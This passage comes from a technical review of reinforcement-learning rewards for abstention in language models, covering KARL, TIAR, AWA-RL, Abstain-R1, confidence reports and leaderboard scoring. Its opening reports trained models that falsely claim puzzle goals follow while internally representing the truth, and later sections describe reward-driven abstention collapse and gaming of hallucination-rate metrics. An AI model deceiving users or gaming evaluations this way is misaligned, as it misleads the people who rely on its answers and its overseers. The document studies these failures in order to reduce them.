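Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on the logic puzzles described earlier, which ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a probe to distinguish puzzles where the goal follows from those where it doesn't. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to ten trained models that had collapsed into claiming, falsely, that the goal followed. It still separated the two kinds of puzzle with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the models still represented whether the goal followed, even though they no longer reported it truthfully.

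However, the probe would have been a poor lie detector without adjustment. Training had shifted its scores so much that it labeled 55% to 98% of the puzzles with unreachable goals as reachable at the original cutoff, in agreement with the false claims. An evaluator would need some puzzles with known answers to set a new cutoff.

This result doesn't directly show what happens when a model falsely says "I don't know". It comes from the logic puzzles, not from the school mathematics problems on which Bottman and Oblomkov's models learned to abstain. The probe also detected whether a puzzle's goal follows, whereas exposing a false "I don't know" would require detecting whether the model could produce the right answer if it tried.

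A probe may not be able to detect whether a model can answer a question correctly before the model tries. Kumaran fitted probes to Gemma 4 31B and found that its activations at the end of the question barely predicted whether its answer would be right (AUROC 0.53). Just after the answer, the AUROC rose to 0.66. A model that abstains at once may never compute the answer that a probe would look for. Davidov and colleagues predicted success somewhat better than chance from the question alone, so the signal isn't always absent.

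*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the opposite failure, in which reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but still answer the unsolvable ones. The mismatch between what a model represents and whether it abstains can therefore go in either direction.

A more direct experiment for false abstentions would train a probe to predict the starting model's success rate on each question, then keep the probe fixed while the model is trained. If the probe still predicted that the model could answer the questions it skipped, and the model answered them correctly when forced to, then it probably kept the information it needed to avoid abstaining falsely.

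## Replacing the fixed credit: credits that vary by question, and confidence reports

A fixed credit rewards abstention equally on easy and impossible questions. Training on hard questions can therefore make a model abstain on easy ones too. To address this, some researchers give less credit for abstaining on questions the model can answer. Others remove abstention from training and have the model report its confidence instead.

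### Credits that depend on the model's success

In KARL's pilot study, abstention took over when the credit was fixed at 0.5. Gao and colleagues instead set the credit c after grading the whole group of eight responses. If none is right, c is 1, and an abstention earns as much as a right answer. If at least one is right, c is 0, and an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller reward for abstaining when more of the group's attempts are right. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and abstaining earns 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the group's attempts that are right. On a scale from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a right one, this is a credit of 1 − p.

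In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed a similar credit for search agents, which are models that look up documents over several steps before answering. Their method, AWA-RL, measures p before training, using a version of the model that never abstains. The credit starts at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A lower γ means a smaller credit for abstaining.

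The table compares these credits. The KARL column gives the average credit when the other seven responses are all attempts, and the AWA-RL column uses γ = 0.2.

| Chance of being right | Fixed credit | TIAR | AWA-RL | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Break-even probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0.25 | about 0.20 |

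Each of these credits falls as p, the chance of being right, rises, so each still has a single break-even probability. A model that knew its chances would therefore answer the same questions under TIAR's credit as under a fixed credit of 0.5. But training pushes harder toward the better choice under TIAR's credit, because answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, more than abstaining, which is twice the difference of p − 0.5 under the fixed credit.

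A stronger push doesn't by itself prevent a model from abstaining on every question. Suppose again that a model has a 25% chance of being right on four questions out of five and a 95% chance on the fifth. The average push on its shared tendency to answer is −0.11 with a fixed credit of 0.5 and −0.22 with TIAR's credit, so both credits push the model toward abstaining. While the model still attempts nearly every question, KARL's credit would push it toward answering, but so would a fixed credit of 0.2.

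Credits based on how serious an error would be, as in the earlier example of films and drug doses, are different because they change the best policy.

### KARL against a fixed credit

The table compares KARL on NaturalQuestions with a fixed credit of 0.5 and with no credit.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | right or wrong only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
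| Llama 3.1-8B | fixed credit of 0.5 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | right or wrong only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fixed credit of 0.5 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Llama trained with KARL gave 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Llama trained with the fixed credit, so 60% of the additional answers were right. KARL therefore does better than the fixed credit if an abstention is worth less than 0.6 of a right answer. If an abstention is worth less than about 0.33, the model trained with no credit does better than both.

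Qwen's results are less favorable, since only 43% of its additional answers were right. Scored at c = 0.5, the fixed-credit version of Qwen averages 0.534 per question and the KARL version 0.511. Gao and colleagues prefer KARL for both models because they use a "Rely" score instead, which strongly penalizes frequent abstention. A model that always abstains gets a Rely score of 0, while one that always answers gets a score equal to its accuracy.

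KARL has a clearer advantage outside the training subject. On biomedical questions, Llama got 57.7% right and 9.5% wrong with KARL, compared with 39.0% and 4.0% with the fixed credit. On multiple-choice science questions, KARL added 8.1 right answers per 100 and only 0.9 wrong ones. Scored at c = 0.5, KARL beats the fixed credit for both models on these two tests and a general-knowledge test. It seems to reduce the spread of unnecessary abstention to other subjects.

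However, the comparison includes only one fixed credit. A fixed credit of 0.3 might also have produced more answers and fewer unnecessary abstentions, so the results don't show that the credit has to vary.

### Does one lucky guess spoil the credit?

KARL treats a question as within the model's knowledge if at least one of eight responses is right, which may seem too generous. If the model has a 10% chance of being right, eight attempts will include a right answer 57% of the time, in which case abstaining earns nothing. On four-option multiple-choice questions, eight blind guesses include a right one 90% of the time. Training with KARL on such questions would therefore rarely reward abstaining, even for a model that knows nothing.

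On open-ended questions, lucky guesses lower the break-even probability without removing the incentive to abstain. Consider a group with seven attempts and one abstention. An attempt earns p on average, and the abstention earns 1 only if all seven attempts fail. Without division by the standard deviation, training favors answering when

p > (1 − p)^7

which means when p is above about 0.20. With division, which Gao and colleagues used, the figure is about 0.22. It also depends on the group size. Without division, it would be about 0.32 for groups of four and 0.13 for groups of sixteen.

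The break-even probability rises toward 0.5 as the model answers less often, because a group with fewer attempts is less likely to contain a right answer. So a developer using KARL can't set the balance between errors and abstentions as directly as with a fixed credit.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama with different group sizes. Groups of four gave 32.2% right answers and 12.0% wrong ones, groups of eight gave 42.7% and 16.7%, and groups of sixteen gave 41.8% and 16.0%. The model trained with groups of sixteen gave slightly fewer wrong answers than the one trained with groups of eight, though the gap is small enough to be chance. If lucky guesses were doing serious harm, the larger groups should have produced more wrong answers.

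The opposite mistake mattered more. If the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, all four attempts are wrong 24% of the time, and training then rewards abstaining on that question. With eight attempts, this happens only 6% of the time. Gao and colleagues blame this mistake for the low accuracy with groups of four.

KARL also needs questions that the model usually gets wrong. When Gao and colleagues used it to train Llama on questions the model already answered correctly about 90% of the time, Llama abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions it answered correctly about 10% of the time worked as well as training on the usual mix. This suggests sampling the model's answers before training to check that enough groups contain no correct answer.

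### Results for TIAR and AWA-RL

When Pan and colleagues put TIAR's credit straight into the reward, training reinforced right answers less on hard questions, where they are rare. In the earlier group of two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, a fixed credit of 0.5 gives a right answer an advantage of +0.625 before any division. TIAR's credit would be 0.67, which raises the group's average and reduces that advantage to +0.58. In a test with Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower with TIAR's credit than with the fixed credit.

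Pan and colleagues solved this by first calculating all advantages with the fixed credit, then adding 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention. This leaves the advantages of right and wrong answers unchanged. In the example, an abstention's advantage after division rises from +0.30 to +0.63.

The gains were small. On AbstentionBench, the collection of unanswerable questions described earlier, TIAR scored higher than the fixed credit on 17 of 31 datasets, using a measure that combines precision and recall. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would still win on at least 17 datasets about 36% of the time. Average accuracy barely changed. Each result comes from a single training run of 20 updates, so this is weak evidence that TIAR improves on the fixed credit.

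Zhang and colleagues report much larger differences for AWA-RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require combining several facts. In some runs they first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of successful searches by a stronger model.

| Fine-tuned first | Credit | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| no | fixed, 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
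| no | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| yes | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| yes | fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| yes | AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| yes | fixed, 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| yes | AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

Without fine-tuning, even a credit of 0.05 made the model stop answering. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fixed credit is too blunt. But they used GRPO with rewards normalized within each group, so even a tiny credit pushes the model strongly toward abstaining when a group has no right answer. An untrained search agent produces many such groups. The collapse may therefore be due more to the normalization than to the fixed credit, and a run without division by the group's standard deviation would have been a fairer test.

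AWA-RL has a second part that can stop such a collapse. After each batch, the training program compares the share of abstentions with a target equal to the average starting credit. If the share exceeds the target, the program lowers the credit, possibly below zero. For example, if the target is 25% and a question's starting credit is 0.3, the credit turns negative once abstentions exceed about 42%. Abstaining on that question then earns less than a wrong answer. To avoid reacting to noise, the program averages the excess over several updates and changes the credit in steps.

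After fine-tuning, the fixed credit worked much better. At roughly the same abstention rate, the AWA-RL model with γ = 0.25 got about 2 percentage points more right than the model trained with a fixed credit of 0.2. At higher abstention rates, the gap nearly disappeared. Scored at c = 0.5, the model trained with a fixed credit of 0.6 and the AWA-RL model with γ = 1 both averaged about 0.65.

AWA-RL also gives more credit for abstaining on subjects where the model starts out weak. Zhang and colleagues warn that language models often know less about minority cultures and less common languages. A credit tied to past success could train the model to abstain on these subjects, and people who ask about them would get fewer answers.

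### Making the model earn the credit

A model can write "I don't know" without trying to answer, and giving credit for the phrase alone doesn't distinguish this from a real attempt. *Abstain-R1* gives full credit only if the model also explains what prevents an answer. One example asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. Saying "I don't know" scores 0.3, and adding that y is undefined raises the score to 1.0. Another language model compares the explanation with a stored one. Any other response to an unanswerable question scores 0.

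On an answerable question, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1, so abstaining is worse than guessing. The table shows how this penalty affected a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained on a set of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable.

| Reward for abstaining on answerable questions | Right, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Also said what was missing |
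|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Without the penalty, the model abstained on more than a third of the answerable questions. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of these extra abstentions, and doubling it changed little.

The reward for explanations had a smaller effect. Without it, the model correctly said what was missing on 50.2% of unanswerable questions, down from 55.1%. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had already raised that share to 37.0%, so the model learned much of the skill from examples.

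This reward has a serious gap. If a question has an answer but is too hard for the model, guessing earns at least 0 and abstaining earns −1. Even a model that can't tell whether the question is answerable may do better to guess. Suppose the odds are even, the model has no chance of solving the problem, and it would correctly say what was missing 80% of the time if the question were unanswerable. Abstaining then earns

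0.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) − 0.5 × 1 = −0.07

while guessing earns 0. The method teaches a model to recognize defective questions, but for hard ones it keeps the incentive to guess. It also requires someone to label every training question as answerable or not and to write an explanation for each defective one.

### Changing the credit during training

KARL's results come from both its credit and a change of reward halfway through training. In the first stage, half of the questions use a right-or-wrong reward and half use KARL's credit. This mix is meant to make the model more accurate while keeping its habit of abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's credit. The table shows the results when Gao and colleagues changed this plan for Llama on NaturalQuestions.

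| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed credit of 0.5 throughout | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL's credit throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| First stage throughout | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Both stages, with only right-or-wrong reward in the first | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |

KARL's credit does about the same as the fixed credit when used throughout training. Most of the gain on this dataset therefore comes from the first stage. None of these runs combined the first stage with a fixed credit in the second, so it is unclear whether the second stage needs a variable one.

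The last row shows the risk of training for accuracy alone. The model stopped abstaining in the first stage, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward. Keeping KARL's credit for half the questions avoided this.

Bottman and Oblomkov propose a similar schedule, called "generous, then cut", and tested it on the logic puzzles described earlier, with their fixed reward for an unproved claim. The developer first makes the reward for a successful attempt high relative to the fixed reward. Once the model succeeds often enough that attempting would still be the better choice at the intended reward, the developer lowers the reward for success to that level.

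For the harder puzzles, the fixed reward was set at about 72% of the reward for a successful attempt. The model initially succeeded in only 66% of its attempts, so attempting earned less on average than the fixed reward. In three runs that used these rewards from the start, the share of honest responses fell to between 4% and 15%, and it was no higher than 47% in any of them after 160 updates. Preliminary training raised the success rate to 77%. In three runs that used the same rewards after this training, the share of honest responses stayed at or above 67%.

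To apply this to abstention, a developer would start with a low credit and raise it later. If the intended credit is 0.8 and the model is right 70% of the time, the developer could train at c = 0.5 until accuracy passes 80%, then switch to 0.8. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test the schedule on abstention, where a low credit may eliminate the abstentions that the higher credit is meant to reward. Their results are good evidence that the order of rewards matters, but a developer would still have to check that the model abstains often enough before raising the credit.

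### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

With confidence reports, the model answers every training question and gives a probability that its answer is correct, so it can't learn to abstain on every question. After training, the developer withholds answers whose stated confidence is below a cutoff.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. Its reward is

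reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (stated confidence − 1 if right, or − 0 if wrong)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. A right answer given with 70% confidence earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and a wrong one earns −0.7² = −0.49. The table shows the average reward when the true chance of being right is 70%.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
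|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The accurate report earns the most. In general, a model that has chance p of being right and reports q earns p² − (q − p)² on average, so it should report q = p and choose the answer with the highest p.

The developer can then use the same trained model for questions where wrong answers do different amounts of harm, such as those about films and drug doses, by setting a separate cutoff for each use.

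#### Why accuracy needs its own reward

Scoring by squared error alone would reward deliberately wrong answers. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence, its average squared error is 0.21. It could reduce this to 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. RLCR prevents this by adding a point for a right answer, so the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

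Damani and colleagues show that the penalty must also have an upper limit. The logarithmic score, another common measure for forecasts, has none. With a 50% chance of being right, a model that reported 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and report 0%, which would earn 0.

Che and colleagues found a problem with giving accuracy a weight of exactly 1, as RLCR does. If the model reports 0% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one. A model that has learned to report 0% on hard questions therefore gets no reward for answering them correctly unless it also reports higher confidence. Che and colleagues prove that any weight above 1 fixes this, and they use 2, so that a right answer reported at 0% earns 1 more than a wrong one.

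They also warn against giving all confidence reports below the cutoff the same score, even though the assistant withholds the answer at both 10% and 40% confidence. With equal scores, a model that is too cautious has no incentive to raise its reports, and in simulations this made the final decisions worse.

#### How well the reports worked

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require several facts, after removing none, one or both of the paragraphs containing the needed facts. Training with RLCR made the model much less overconfident than training with a right-or-wrong reward, with almost no loss of accuracy. The RLCR model got 62.1% of questions right, compared with 63.0% for the other model, and its calibration error, an average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other question sets, its calibration error was 0.21 instead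 of 0.46.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions about when to abstain. A model that was right about 62% of the time and reported 62% confidence for every question would have a calibration error close to zero, but no cutoff could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its average squared error would be about 0.24, only a little worse than RLCR's 0.21. With RLCR, a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time. The probability the right-or-wrong model gave to the words of its answer did slightly better on this measure, at 72%, although it was badly overconfident. On the other question sets, RLCR did better, with 68% against 60%.

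*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, trains a model to state probabilities and to abstain when they fall below a threshold set by the user. The model can also mark individual claims as uncertain instead of withholding the whole response. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, abstaining raised the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.207 for GPT-5. These figures measure how much each model gained by withholding answers, so they don't show which model solved more problems.

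The reward can also include a threshold set by the user. Pan and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user specifies a risk level t and abstaining earns 2t − 1, equivalent to a credit of t. This method is as flexible as a confidence report, but the model must learn to abstain differently at each risk level, and the small model in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment did this poorly.

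Che and colleagues tested their version on the same kind of question mix that had made Qwen2.5-1.5B stop answering under a fixed penalty. In three runs, coverage on easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, while accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. These are large improvements over a collapsed model, but a small program read the confidence from the model's activations, so the runs don't show that the model could state its confidence in words. Damani and colleagues' model wrote its own confidence reports, but they were less accurate on unfamiliar questions.

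Confidence reports also have drawbacks. The model must work out an answer to every question, even a hopeless one, so the method saves no computing time. Withholding the answer afterwards is enough for a trivia question, but it is too late if an agent has already deleted a file or sent an email. But the developer still has the withheld answer and can offer it to a user who wants a guess.

### When to keep the fixed credit

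A fixed credit is still a good choice when errors are about equally harmful on all questions and the model is already right more often than the credit requires. For example, a fixed credit of 0.5 worked well with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, so varying it by question would have helped little.

The training method must preserve the size of the credit, so *EchoSpec* (2026), which trains search agents with a fixed error penalty, keeps rewards on their original scale instead of dividing them by the group's standard deviation. A developer whose model collapses at a small credit should try removing that division before adopting a more complicated reward.

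*EchoSpec* also rewards effort without changing the break-even rule. Its agent earns the same bonus for finding the relevant documents whether it then answers or abstains, so the bonus doesn't affect that choice once the search is over. It does make searching more worthwhile than giving up at the start.

A lower fixed credit is also much easier to try than most of the alternatives. AWA-RL must sample answers to every training question in advance, and *Abstain-R1* needs labels and written explanations. KARL uses the responses that GRPO already samples, but it still has to change the reward partway through training.

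A test that compares several models should usually keep the credit fixed as well. Under TIAR's rule, a model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly would earn 0.9 for abstaining. A model with an 80% chance would earn 0.8 on average for answering, so the weaker model would score higher.

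## What public tests and deployed assistants reward

AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test mentioned earlier, uses the same fixed credit for every model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs it and publishes a ranking. The original version had 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models answer from memory, without web search, and the company filtered the questions to be difficult for leading models.

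The test adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, and its Omniscience Index scales the average to between −100 and 100. An index of I equals an average score of (I + 100)/200 at c = 0.5. Claude 4.1 Opus led at launch with an index of 4.8, or an average score of 0.524. A model that never answered would have scored 0.5 and come fourth out of 36. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

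The prompt tells a model to say so if it doesn't know the answer, because this is better than getting the answer wrong, but it doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. An abstention is better than a wrong answer at any credit above 0, so the prompt doesn't settle whether a model with a 30% chance of being right should answer. The index therefore partly measures how well a model's tendency to answer or abstain happens to fit a 50% threshold. Stating the penalty in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would remove that element of luck.

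Jackson and colleagues' grader also has a category for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. These get the same score as an abstention. So does a reply that admits ignorance and then guesses, which means that adding a guess to "I don't know" doesn't change the score. In one of the grader's examples, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have. One of the names is right, but the grader still has to mark the question as not attempted.

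### How answering less lowers the hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis also ranks models by their hallucination rate, defined as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. A model can easily lower it by answering fewer questions. The table shows what happens to an invented model that starts with 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions per 100 questions.

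| Change in behavior | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 30 |
| Skips 10 questions it would have got right | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 20 |
| Drops half its answers at random | 30 | 15 | 55 | 21% | 15 |
| Drops 25 doubtful answers, 20 of them wrong | 55 | 10 | 35 | 22% | 45 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

If the model skips 10 questions that it would have answered correctly, its hallucination rate falls from 75% to 60% because the skipped questions enlarge the denominator, even though it still makes all the same errors. A model that drops answers at random has nearly the same hallucination rate as one that drops its doubtful answers, but the second model's index is three times as high.

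This protection applies only to models that are right more often than wrong. Suppose a model has 40 right answers, 50 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, for an index of −10. If it instead abstains on a random half of the questions it answered, its index rises to −5 and its hallucination rate falls from 83% to 31%. Most of the 36 models at launch were in this position, with an index below zero.

The next table gives results for four of them. The shares of wrong answers and some other figures are calculated from the accuracy, hallucination rate or index that Jackson and colleagues report.

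| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked above GPT-5 with less than half as many right answers, but that order depends on the penalty for errors. GPT-5 would rank higher if the credit for abstaining were below about 0.45. Jackson and colleagues mention that a later version might subtract only half a point for an error, which is equivalent to giving one-third credit for abstaining. GPT-5 would then score about 14 and Haiku about 5, and both would score higher than a model that never answers.

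### Newer results

Developers have since greatly reduced errors on this test. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis measured 56% accuracy and an index of 16 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 55% accuracy and an index of 33 for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% to 22%, while accuracy fell by only one percentage point. These figures don't show whether Google changed a reward or did something else.

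In October 2026 the company released a new version with 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable. The payoffs are the same, but the index is now called the Net Score.

In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a Net Score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, though Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 differ.

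| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Carbon is the better choice if an abstention is worth more than about 0.35 of a right answer. Below that, Fable 5.1 is better. Someone who checks every answer anyway might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

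A model that never answers would still score 0, but that is now far below the leaders, so the Net Score is much harder to game at the top of the table than it was in 2025. The hallucination rate is as easy to game as before. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its Net Score isn't among the top three, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right and abstained or been only partly right on about half or more. On the original version, Artificial Analysis at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small probably achieves this by hardly ever answering.

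### A composite score that can punish right answers

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, which gets more attention than any one of them. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 of the index's 100 points for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. The index doesn't use the Net Score.

Adding the two separately has an odd effect. Take a model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions per 100 questions, about the same as Fable 5.1. It earns 6.8 points for accuracy and

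5 × (1 − 22/32) = 1.56

for its hallucination rate, or 8.36 altogether. Now suppose its developer teaches it the answers to the 10 questions it skipped. It has 78 right answers and still only 22 wrong ones, so its Net Score rises from 46 to 56. But every question it doesn't get right is now one it gets wrong, which puts its hallucination rate at 100%. It earns 7.8 points for accuracy and nothing for the rest, so its contribution to the Intelligence Index falls by more than half a point.

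The 5 points for a low hallucination rate are the only ones in the index that a model can earn by leaving a question unanswered, judging from the company's descriptions of the nine tests. That is more credit for abstaining than most of the leaderboards in Kalai and colleagues' count gave, but on the other 95 points a model still does better to attempt an answer, however unlikely it is to be right.

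### Credit that rises with accuracy

Scoring of this kind predates chatbots. In *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) started with payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong one, and showed that these are equivalent to giving 0.5 credit for each unanswered question. They questioned both the value of 0.5 and the use of any constant, objecting that a fixed credit rewards every system equally for not answering, regardless of how accurate its other answers are.

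Their alternative, c@1, treats unanswered questions as if the system had answered them with the accuracy it has already shown:

c@1 = share right + (share unanswered × share right)

A system that answers everything scores its ordinary accuracy, and one that answers nothing scores 0. Peñas and Rodrigo also considered setting the credit for unanswered questions to precision, the share of given answers that are right. The score would then equal precision, so a system could get full marks by answering one question it was sure of and skipping the rest.

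They applied c@1 to systems from a 2009 question-answering competition with 500 questions.

| System | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy | c@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icia091ro (Romanian) | 237 | 156 | 107 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| uaic092ro (Romanian) | 236 | 264 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| loga092de (German) | 187 | 230 | 83 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| base092de (German) | 189 | 311 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two Romanian systems, although one made 108 fewer errors. On samples of 250 questions, Peñas and Rodrigo needed a c@1 gap of 0.09 to be 95% confident that the higher-scoring system was better, the same gap as for accuracy. So a test doesn't need more questions to use c@1.

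The break-even probability now depends on the system. Let a be the share of questions it gets right and u the share it leaves unanswered. Answering one more question gives up a credit of a. In return, a right answer earns 1 and slightly raises the credit on all the other unanswered questions, which is worth another u. Answering therefore pays when

p × (1 + u) > a, or p > a/(1 + u)

Under c@1, a system that gets 60% of questions right and leaves 20% unanswered should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. If it got only 20% right, with the same share unanswered, that threshold would fall to about 17%. The measure is therefore most lenient toward guessing by weak systems, which make the most errors. It does stop poor systems from raising their scores by leaving questions unanswered, as Peñas and Rodrigo wanted, but reducing those systems' wrong answers would require a fixed credit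 for abstaining.

It also barely penalizes strong systems for skipping questions they could answer. A model that knew every answer could skip a tenth of the questions and still score 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. With a fixed credit of 0.5 per skipped question, it would score 0.95.

On the AA-Omniscience launch results, c@1 is about 0.48 for Claude 4.1 Opus, 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.26 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, if partly right answers count as unanswered. GPT-5 moves back above Haiku, and a model that never answers drops from fourth place to last.

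A public competition adopted the same aim in 2011. *Evaluating Machine Reading Systems through Comprehension Tests* (Peñas, Hovy and colleagues, 2012) describes a reading test scored to encourage systems to leave questions unanswered instead of answering them wrongly. Twelve groups took part and submitted 62 sets of answers. The idea was therefore well known in the field more than a decade before the leaderboards of 2025, most of which gave no credit for abstaining.

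### What the developers' rules leave out

The payoffs of AA-Omniscience are public, but those a developer uses in training are harder to find. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks abstaining below a right answer and above a wrong one, but it assigns no points. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, a credit of either 0.05 or 0.95 for abstaining would fit that ranking, so it gives almost no guidance on how often the model should abstain.

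An outsider can still estimate the threshold from a model's behavior. They can measure the model's success rate on each question in a forced-answer test, then find the rate above which it usually answers when allowed to abstain. If a model answers most questions it gets right at least 30% of the time and skips most of the others, it behaves as if the credit for abstaining were about 0.3.

Such an estimate would describe the finished model, not the reward that produced it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation or adding a bonus for formatting can shift the break-even point during training, and the instructions a company adds to its product can shift the behavior again. Customers care about the behavior, so these estimates would be useful even if developers published their payoffs. They would be more useful if evaluators repeated them by subject, since a model trained to abstain on one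 kind of question may also abstain on others.

### Would users leave?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, raised a commercial objection in a 2025 essay for The Conversation. Live Science also published the essay, as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing does not dispute the mathematics and accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations, but argues that people want a confident answer to any question. Xing's central prediction, as summarized in Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, is that many users would probably give up on ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of requests.

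This is only a prediction, but it is plausible because an abstention disappoints the user at once, while a wrong answer may go unnoticed for weeks or forever. Suppose an assistant starts abstaining on 30 out of 100 requests and would have been right on 3 of those. The user is spared 27 errors but sees 30 failures. A company that judged the change by user satisfaction at the end of each conversation could easily conclude that it had made the product worse.

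The 30% may be too high for ordinary use, however. Gemini 4 Carbon failed to give a full answer to about 37% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, but the benchmark's makers chose those questions to be hard for leading models. Most people don't ask a chatbot for details such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An assistant with the same threshold would abstain much less often on everyday requests because it is more likely to answer them correctly.

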